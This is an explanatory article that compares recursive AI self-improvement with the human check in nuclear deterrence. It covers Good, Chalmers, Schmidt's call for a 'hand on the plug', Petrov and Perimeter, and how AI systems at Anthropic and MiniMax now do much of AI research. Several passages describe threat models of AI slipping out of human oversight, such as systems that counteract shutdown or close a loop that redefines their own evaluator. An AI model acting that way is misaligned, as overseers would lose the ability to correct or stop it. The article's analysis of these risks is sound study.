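# Self-improving AI and the loss of the human check: the comparison with nuclear deterrence and how close AI systems are to autonomy

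## What the claim says

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide to carry out the threat, so deterrence has always depended on people as well as weapons. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one easier to produce. It was a thought experiment for decades, but Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the prospect as "ever closer to reality".

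Writers who fear self-improving AI often explain the fear by a contrast with the bomb. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported the version that the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave to a London audience: atom bombs could not make decisions, a human took the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and AI is the first tool that can decide by itself. In steps, the argument runs:

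1. Nuclear weapons go off in war only if people decide to use them.
2. This gave people time and reason to hold back, which helped keep deterrence stable.
3. An AI system that improves itself could outgrow its overseers' ability to understand and correct it.
4. A system that acts on its own decisions needs no human to consent.
5. So the human check disappears.

The argument combines ideas from several people who were making different points, and some of them claimed much less than it concludes.

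Premises 1 and 2 are historical. Few people would dispute premise 1 as a description of the two wartime uses. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is a causal claim about wars that did not happen. Its defenders point to cases such as that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. Premise 3 is technical, and evidence about real systems could support or count against it. Premise 4 is conceptual and true more or less by definition, so it is not evidence about whether any such system exists or ever will.

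### The terms

A human check is a point at which a person must decide whether an action with grave consequences goes ahead. For example, a pharmacist who has to sign before a dangerous drug is dispensed is a human check only if the pharmacist can refuse to sign.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little, since it picks its own route around the furniture. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Harari gave the example of a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reported. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would compare flights, fill in the forms and pay.

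The nearest everyday case of recursive self-improvement is probably a machine shop, where a good lathe cuts the parts for a more accurate lathe, which then cuts even better parts. Sharpening a kitchen knife is ordinary improvement, because the sharper knife is no better at sharpening. AI R&D automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do, with or without human direction. Humans can still fully direct the work when that share is high, just as a baker can still decide what to bake when machines do nine-tenths of the work.

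The words "self" and "decide" can suggest more than the argument requires. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, defines recursive self-improvement much as above and adds in a footnote that "self" is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself. As for "decide", Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah notes in an opinion piece for South Africa's Mail & Guardian that a system needs neither consciousness nor human-like intent to break a goal into tasks and choose actions.

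### Which check disappears

The conclusion could refer to either of two checks. One is the person whose decision is needed before a nuclear weapon is used. A state would remove that check only by handing launch decisions to a machine, and a crude program that never improves would be enough. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, addressed this danger at an event held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. According to Jaworek, who directs its nuclear policy programme, Schmidt warned of "Dr. Strangelove scenarios", called final human authority a vital safeguard, and said that shrinking decision times put meaningful human control at risk.

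The other check is the person who can stop an AI system from doing something grave. On this reading, nuclear weapons are only a comparison. A bomb needs a user, whereas a system that acts on its own decisions would be something like the weapon and the user in one. This reading is more interesting, and it is the only one on which premise 3 contributes to the argument. The two readings can also overlap. In Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, an interview from 2024, Schmidt imagined a runaway agent that gains access to a weapon and launches it because it believes it is playing a game.

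Even on the second reading, getting from premise 4 to the conclusion requires a further premise, that the system has the means to do grave harm. A chess program that plays against itself all night acts without anyone's consent but threatens nobody. Premise 4 also doesn't establish that the check is lost permanently, since an owner who lets a system act without approval can ordinarily withdraw the permission later. Premise 3 is there to rule this out. If the overseers can no longer tell what needs correcting, or can no longer make a correction last, they have lost the check for good.

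### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Premise 3 goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In an early sketch of the idea (Good, 1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a clever baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He said an explosive development in science would follow.

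The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

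Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers nearly always cut the second half of that sentence, which changes what one can attribute to Good. Good wrote that the conclusion holds provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore asserted that machines would surpass people intellectually but left open whether people would stay in charge, and he expected the instructions for staying in charge to come from the machine. Good's 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not a pessimist at the time.

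He later reversed himself. Barrat found a biographical note that Good submitted when he received an award in 1998. In it Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction" because, he wrote, international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The later Good does assert a loss of control, but he attributes it to rivalry between countries, whereas in Premise 3 the cause is the gap in understanding between a machine and its overseers. An agreement between rivals might ease the rivalry, but it would not narrow that gap.

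The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into premises that a critic can attack one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is that, there will soon after be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

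Each line carries the rider "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The rider deals with a gap in the original, where Good moves from what a machine *could* design to what *would* then happen. It also limits how far anyone can lean on Good here. Active prevention covers the case in which people see the next step coming and refuse it, which is a human check applied to research. Good's argument, in Chalmers's careful form, gives superintelligence on condition that nobody successfully refuses. It cannot also serve as proof that refusing will become impossible. (Good's timing was off as well: Chalmers records that he predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.)

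### Schmidt and the plug

The idea of switching the machine off dates back to at least 1951, when Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark.

Schmidt gave his version of the claim in a television interview with ABC News on 15 December 2024. He said people will eventually tell the computer to learn and do everything, and he considered that point dangerous: "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) adds that Schmidt wanted somebody with a metaphorical "hand on the plug", and that people would have to make sure the AI could not counteract the shutdown.

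He has drawn the line in other places too. In the Noema interview, he said the time to consider pulling the plug is when agents communicate and act in ways that people do not understand. At an Axios event in 2023, according to The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years*, he said the danger starts when the computer makes "its own decision to do things". The first remark concerns loss of understanding (premise 3), and the second concerns self-directed action (premise 4). Either could happen without the other, so the remarks do not give a single criterion for when to unplug. Schmidt has more or less conceded this. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) quotes him as wanting humans in charge and adding that there is no agreement on where the limit lies.

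His statements about whether self-improvement has already begun are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 he told an audience that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and no longer have to listen to people. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* reports this, along with his remark that scientists are in charge and AI helps them, which he said is the right order. At Harvard in December 2025, he defined recursive self-improvement as the system "learning on its own" and said that this was not true today, because someone still has to tell the machine to learn. He expected that to change within four years. He may have revised his view, but it seems at least as likely that he meant different things by self-improvement. In April he may have meant systems that generate hypotheses, test them in robotic laboratories and learn from the results, and in December systems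 that start learning without being told to.

Schmidt therefore asserts much of premises 3 and 4, as forecasts. He does not assert the conclusion, since a person ready to pull the plug is still a check of some kind. His nuclear comparisons mostly concern treaties. He told the Axios audience that it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to get a treaty on nuclear tests, and that we don't have that much time now. Speaking to Noema, he proposed a "no-surprise rule", under which each country would tell the other before training something entirely new, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge missile launches.

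Being able to unplug an AI system is a weaker human check than having to order a nuclear launch. A nuclear weapon isn't launched unless a person orders it, but an AI system keeps running unless a person stops it. That person has to notice the problem in time and understand it well enough to be sure, and the switch still has to work. Premise 3 bears on all three conditions.

Ohemeng-Boamah's piece comes closest to combining premises 3 and 4 with the conclusion, although it doesn't cover the nuclear history. He writes that even the most sophisticated machines so far have relied on people to set their goals and answer for their actions, and that a system able to alter its own architecture with little oversight might become difficult to audit or contain. He adds, in a point that bears on premise 2, that conscience, social pressure, law and punishment restrain people, however imperfectly, but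 that none of these applies directly to an autonomous AI. If human decisions steadied deterrence, they did so partly because the person deciding had something to lose, and a decision-maker with nothing to lose would not have the same effect.

### Improving AI and acting without approval

Schmidt's phrase "learning on its own" covers both making AI better and acting without anyone's approval, but a system can do one without the other.

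| | People approve every consequential step | The system acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| It improves AI | Supervised improvement: a model proposes changes to the code that trains its successor, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one | Autonomous improvement: agents design, train and release their successor, and nobody signs off |
| It does not improve AI | Supervised tool: a chatbot drafts a letter, and a person decides whether to send it | Autonomous tool: a program trades shares overnight on its own rules |

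The argument concerns autonomous improvement, where premises 3 and 4 both apply, but people often count evidence from the other cells towards it. An autonomous tool can do serious damage, and even rewrite itself, without improving anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a classification of self-modifying systems by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His lowest level includes the polymorphic virus, which alters its own code without necessarily performing any better. His middle level, weak self-improvement, covers systems that optimise within a fixed framework and meet diminishing returns. Only systems at the top level improve their capacity to improve, and as of July 2026 the paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. None of these levels specifies whether a person approved the change.

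*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself, since it can run through a research process involving agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. More AI participation in that process does not by itself show a sustained loop of improvement. The paper reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. It says that anyone who uses the term should specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

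Other sources use the term "self-improvement" more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey, requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version from then on. An agent that edits its own standing instructions after a mistake might qualify, though most people would not compare such an agent to nuclear weapons. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, finds that researchers use the term for anything from a model revising its draft answer to a system that conducts AI research autonomously.

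Both properties come in degrees, so the boundaries between the table's cells are not sharp. The same survey describes a continuum proposed by the AI company Anthropic, from humans writing all the code, through chatbot help and coding agents, to agents that design and train their successors. As a developer moves along this continuum, AI contributes more and people direct it less, which may be why the two properties are so easy to confuse.

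They also affect each other. Suppose an engineer must approve every change, and she keeps approving them even though they come faster than she can read them and rest on ideas she cannot follow. By the definition above, she remains a check only if she can refuse, and if she doesn't understand a proposal, her decision to refuse it is close to random. Schmidt told Noema that monitoring new models is too hard for humans alone and that the industry will end up with "AI checking AI". A laboratory that works this way could gradually move from supervised to autonomous improvement without anyone deciding to remove the check, even while a human still signs off on every step.

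## How human decisions worked as a check in nuclear deterrence

Premise 2 is that deterrence stayed stable partly because people had time and reason to hold back. Judging this premise requires knowing what else keeps deterrence stable and where in the process a person could refuse.

### What deterrence needs

To deter country B from attacking, country A needs forces that could survive B's attack and hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines carrying missiles are the usual choice because they are hard to find. A's threat must also be credible, which means B believes A might retaliate. And B has to prefer restraint to a war in which it loses its cities.

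Let G be what B would gain by attacking, L what it would lose if A retaliated, and p the probability B assigns to retaliation. B does better by holding back when p × L > G. Because L is so large, even a small p can be enough. If L is a thousand times G, p only has to exceed one in a thousand. But B might also suffer a nuclear strike without having attacked, because A misreads a radar screen or decides to shoot first. If the probability of that is q, restraint lowers B's risk of being struck only by p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > G.

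A threat therefore deters best when the probability of retaliation is high after an attack (p) and very low otherwise (q). Having a person decide whether to fire lowers q, because they can refuse to act on a false alarm, which helps stability. But it also lowers p, because they might be unwilling to kill millions in revenge, and this weakens the threat.

Second-strike forces also give a country time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a stable situation as one in which neither side feels pressure to strike pre-emptively, even in a crisis. A country that would lose all its missiles in a surprise attack has to use them on the first warning, but one with submarines at sea can wait, as long as nobody can find them.

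### From a warning to a launch order

Films tend to show one dramatic decision by a head of state. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, objects that this decision should come at the end of a long process involving many connected systems. (He is a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre.) In simplified form, a warning of attack leads to a launch like this:

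1. Satellites or radars register what looks like a missile launch, and software turns the signals into an alert.
2. A watch officer judges whether the alert is genuine and reports it, or doesn't.
3. Commanders and advisers compare the alert with other information and put options to the leader.
4. The leader decides.
5. Communications systems carry the order to the forces.
6. Crews carry it out.

A person can stop the process at steps 2, 3, 4 and 6. The leader can refuse for any reason, and the watch officer can stop it by disbelieving the alert. The crews are a weaker check by design. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that American crews train extensively so that they will follow a president's order. Step 5 has involved automation since the Cold War. Horowitz writes that a human had to activate the American system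 for emergency messages, but it then delivered the launch order automatically.

The value of these checks depends on how much time leaders have. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. That window applies when a state plans to retaliate before the incoming missiles land (launch on warning). Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

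### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors. In Horowitz's account, he correctly reported a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give a slightly different account in *Delegating Destruction*, where he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. He believed the computer had made an error.

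Petrov's doubt shows what a person could add at step 2. Besides judging the signals, he could ask whether the software that classified them was wrong.

It is harder to say how close the world came to war. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. But his superiors would still have had to believe the alert, and the political leadership would have had to order a strike. They might well have done so, given how little time they had. The episode shows that the check at step 2 worked once, with this officer on duty, but not whether the checks at steps 3 and 4 would have worked.

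Officers who distrust their instruments may also dismiss a real attack. Shanahan mostly worries about people trusting machines too much, but he adds in a note that dismissing machines in favour of gut instinct could be equally calamitous.

### Perimeter

Petrov faced a false warning of an attack. Soviet planners also had to consider a real attack that killed the leadership before it could order a response, and they developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, for that case.

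Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Perimeter worked. Somebody first had to activate the system. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system tested its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it would also fire communication rockets to notify commanders of the launch order. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active.

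On this description, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left a person to act on it. Sensor readings and a dead communication line replaced the judgements at steps 2 to 4, and one official took the leadership's place. He was a human check only if he could refuse. Presumably he was physically able to, but he would have been in a bunker with no word from Moscow and instruments that registered nuclear explosions, so he would have had little to base a refusal on, and less than Petrov had.

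A system like this might strengthen the check that leaders provide. Leaders who think a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate are under pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning. If they expect retaliation to follow even after their deaths, they can wait to find out whether the missiles are real. This argument about incentives works only if the leaders trust the automated system more than they fear it.

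The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper). According to McGuire, Moscow relied less on people because it did not trust them to use the weapons and had a less professional military. If he is right, the Soviet Union automated part of the launch process because it feared that a person would act as a check when leaders wanted to launch.

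### Did people make deterrence stable?

The best evidence for premise 2 is that early-warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War and nobody launched. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, offered a motive when he told ChinaTalk that people in power in Washington, Moscow and Beijing really did not want to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of what can happen when nobody has time to intervene. Automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of value within minutes, and although the market recovered, a city would not recover from a nuclear strike.

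Second-strike forces explain why nobody decided to attack, and a sceptic could argue that any leader facing certain retaliation would have behaved the same way. But these forces can't explain why nobody retaliated by mistake, because a person who believes an attack has already started can no longer be deterred. Preventing that mistake requires someone to doubt the warning. That doubt also depends on second-strike forces, since an officer or a leader can risk acting on it only if waiting isn't suicidal.

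People also caused many of the dangers that other people averted. In the 1950s Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither gap existed, but belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to AI Frontiers. The essay adds that American advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the frantic early days of the crisis, then dropped them after longer discussion. In 1999 Pakistan started a war between two nuclear powers by sending troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result.

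Near misses are also a biased sample. If the people on duty stop each of five serious false alarms with probability 0.99, the world gets through all five about 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the world gets through about 8% of the time. In both cases, historians in a world that survived would see the same record of five alarms and five sensible officers. If failure would have left nobody to write the record, they can't tell from it whether good judgement or good luck prevented war. Many failures would have left survivors, though, since a nuclear war could stop short of killing everyone, so the clean record since 1945 is still some evidence of good judgement. Memory probably adds another bias, because people remember a man overruling a faulty computer more readily than a computer catching a man's mistake.

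No nuclear power is known to have handed its launch decision entirely to a machine, so the human record can't be compared with that of a fully automated system. The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 2, that people with enough time and some independent information have stopped machine errors. The historical record is not enough to determine whether people made deterrence more stable overall, given that they also started crises.

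### Threats that gain force when control is lost

Premise 2 also faces the argument that human control can weaken a threat. Once both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, carrying out a nuclear threat is close to suicide, so a rival may reasonably doubt that any sane leader would do it. Charles de Gaulle doubted whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this. In the example that Schwartz and Horowitz retell, two mountain climbers share a rope. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe him. But if the first climber moves towards the edge, he makes an accident more likely, and his partner may give in to avoid it. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". In the algebra above, the climber raises p even if nobody believes he wants to die.

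A computer could take this further, since the consequences of retaliation don't affect its decision unless somebody programs it to account for them. In three survey experiments published in January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Respondents read either that humans keep control of the decision or that AI systems will launch automatically once Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO's intervention. Both groups learn that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order.

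| | UK citizens, September 2023 | UK citizens, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person reads one threat | The same, without the sentence naming Putin or a computer as final decision-maker | Each person reads both threats, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both threats |
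| Support for intervening | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of citizens strongly opposed crossing Putin's line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary one. Overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%, so automating the threat gave little advantage. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 summary, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

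The citizens' answers are a little hard to explain. Automation raised their estimates of the chance of a strike if NATO intervened (p) and of an accidental strike if it didn't (q) by about the same amount. On a simple calculation, restraint became no more worthwhile than before, yet more citizens wanted to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself push people to give in. That makes sense if giving in gets the system switched off, but if Russia leaves it on, the accident risk remains. The MPs' answers are even harder to explain, since neither of their estimates changed significantly. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

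Respondents in the scenario also knew that the system was on. Convincing a real rival of this may be the hardest part, since a government would have to do it without handing over the source code, and the rival would know that bluffing is easier than building the system. The study is therefore better evidence of how people might react if they believed a claim of automation than of whether anyone could make the claim believable. Even so, it identifies a motive that premise 2 leaves out. A leader who wants to coerce a rival has something to gain from weakening the human check, or from appearing to.

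### What states have promised

Formal promises to keep the check are recent. McGuire says he suggested one at the White House in mid-2021, and remembers Defense Department officials asking why anyone would do otherwise. A national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt had recommended restrictions that year. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar promises later that year.

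China followed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported. The statement is narrower than the American commitment of 2022 because it doesn't cover the actions that inform the decision. Vaddi, who worked on these issues in the administration, described it as the same sentence in two readouts rather than an agreement. As far as is publicly known, Donald Trump has not rescinded it, according to a Lawfare podcast.

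In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress welcomes AI in early warning and planning but states a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). These safeguards include the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the earlier statements because it could require a person at each point of execution, such as a theater commander, as well as at the top. However, the section is a statement of policy and sets out no penalty, reporting duty or test of compliance.

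Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no comparable pledge. India told a United Nations debate in October 2026 that humans should make the decision (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). But states that endorse the principle may still resist binding themselves to it. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 General Assembly resolution calling for exclusive human control, and these states objected that its wording was vague.

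### Whether the check can erode without a handover

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that leaders will never hand over the launch decision to a machine, and that the Lima statement was easy to make because neither leader would have considered doing so. Politicians trust their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed letting a machine decide on nuclear war could expect his career to end quickly. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds launch authority. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

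This is fairly persuasive as a claim about deliberate delegation. Schwartz and Horowitz, who have studied the temptation most closely, also think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but they worry about a leader who fears losing command in a first strike or is losing a conventional war. Still, "never" is hard to accept without qualification, because the Soviet leadership used Perimeter to arrange for authority to pass automatically, though only to another person.

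Others think the check can weaken while the leader keeps full authority. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and Horowitz applies it to Petrov's job. Developers would have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated attacks, because there is almost no real data on nuclear war. If officials trusted the system completely, they might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them all. If they kept the officers, someone in Petrov's position might assume that the machine was right. He could still reject the alert, but he would be less likely to do so.

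Shanahan is concerned about an earlier stage, where AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems could shape the information that reaches a leader, who might not know that AI was involved. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that omit the more creative ways out of a crisis. A president who chose from such a menu would still meet the literal terms of the Lima statement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on military AI in general, claims that short decision times and automation bias systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. "Systematically" is probably too strong for nuclear command, which has several layers of review and where Petrov resisted the pressure.

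The two camps disagree less about decision time than they appear to. AI Frontiers rejects the idea of a handover but warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which it says rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut the decision window from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Vaddi suggests that AI might also give a president more time and better information by speeding up detection and analysis, and McGuire calls a blanket ban on AI in nuclear command systems "profoundly wrong" for a similar reason. Which effect is larger will depend on what each state builds, which Vaddi describes as a well-kept secret.

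Outside accounts differ somewhat on how far militaries have brought AI into nuclear command systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, though he thought indirect use was almost certain. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Kimball wrote a few months later that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. These accounts may differ partly because they define integration differently. For example, software that protects a command network from hackers is part of the system but plays no role in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

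Kimball also observes that states have no agreed definition of a human in the loop. A proposal by Klare and Liang in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) would make the phrase more specific. They want states to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the output of one into the other. The design would then require someone in Petrov's role, but that person could protect against a false alarm only with a few minutes to think and some source of information besides the algorithm.

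## How AI systems take part in improving AI

Like a nuclear launch order, a new AI model goes through several people who could stop it. AI systems have already taken over much of their work, but far more at some steps than at others.

### One cycle of development

In a simplified version of AI development, a developer chooses a question, proposes a change, writes the code, runs an experiment, judges the result, trains the next model and decides whether to deploy it.

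People still choose which research questions to pursue. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff are still better than Claude, the company's family of models, at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. One researcher told the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which code the AI should improve. In a related test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and showed its models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. These results don't show that the models are better than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher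 had chosen badly. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than choosing the project, and a poorly chosen project can produce nothing useful even if every later step goes well.

Once someone has set the goal, AI systems can propose ways to improve AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had written the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a common problem with proposals that work on small models.

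AI does more of the coding than of any other step in AI development, and Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and research systems. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the Chinese company MiniMax, where an internal model called M2.7 wrote the entire workspace in which the company's research agent operates. The paper sums up the principle as "humans steer while models build". People set the task and review the code, but they may not keep up with the reviewing. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, but a retrospective check found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

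M2.7 also helps run experiments by reading logs, diagnosing odd measurements, fixing bugs and adjusting settings. MiniMax estimates that this covers 30% to 50% of the daily work. People plan the experiments. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that what can go wrong depends on the size of the model. Researchers can repeat a run with little compute until the noise averages out if the model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With 30 billion, each repeat is a full training run, so a lucky result is harder to tell from a real one.

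Software and people both judge the results. Automatic tests produce a score, and at MiniMax, researchers review the agent's output and decide what to do next. If the score is misleading and nobody notices, the developer keeps bad changes and builds on them.

Training the next model has two main stages. Pre-training, which is very expensive, teaches the model to predict text, and post-training then improves particular skills such as reasoning. Shi and colleagues report that AI agents have carried out post-training without human help, though people supplied the pre-trained model, the computers and working training code. Anthropic writes that no system can yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. A flaw introduced during training could end up in the model that does the next round of research.

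None of these developers describes an AI system deciding whether to release a model. But the human decision about public release may come too late to serve as the check, because a model can help build its successor before anyone makes that decision. Anthropic's charts list "internal access" to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release, and staff were using it for coding before then.

### Why the loop runs through an organisation

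Improving a modern model takes a whole organisation, whereas Good pictured one machine designing a better one. A model is poorly suited to rewriting itself because it consists of billions of numbers, and neither people nor models have a method for making it generally more capable by editing them one at a time. The organisation has to change the training data, the training code or the tests, and then train a new model, which takes days or weeks of computer time.

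The loop in which AI systems help improve AI is slow to close. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research and development as a single system and includes the delay before an improvement raises research productivity. Such a delay gives people time to refuse the next step, although each of them probably sees only part of the loop.

Programs can rewrite themselves in a limited sense. An AI agent is a model plus a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The harness is ordinary text, so the agent can edit it. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, traces how this developed. In STOP, from 2024, a program for improving other programs was run on its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 proposed the changes and fell when weaker models did. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, edits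 its own code, tests each change on coding problems and keeps an archive of past versions to branch from. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. In all three, the underlying model stays the same unless somebody replaces it.

MiniMax tried something similar on a tool it uses for programming. Its model M2.7 spent 100 rounds analysing failures, changing the tool's code and testing the changes, without human intervention. Performance on the company's own tests rose by 30%. The changes included a mechanism that detects when an agent is stuck repeating itself.

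### Three ways to classify self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of July 2026, sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves:

- its behaviour while in use, for example by redrafting answers or adding to its memory (393 papers)
- its own weights, through training on data or rewards that it generates (340)
- its evaluator, meaning whatever decides which version is better (318)
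- the research process itself (139)

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The survey also classifies improvement loops by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. A closed loop has no human review.

Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group. Very few describe a closed loop that improves its own evaluator. According to the survey, this combination is the most consequential because such a system could redefine what counts as better. The counts are approximate because the papers were classified mostly by keyword and only one person checked the results. The counts also cover only published work, so AI companies may have gone further in private.

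The stages of Anthropic's continuum follow the history of the company's own work. Its staff began using chatbots in 2023 and coding agents in 2025. Today's agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents train their successors.

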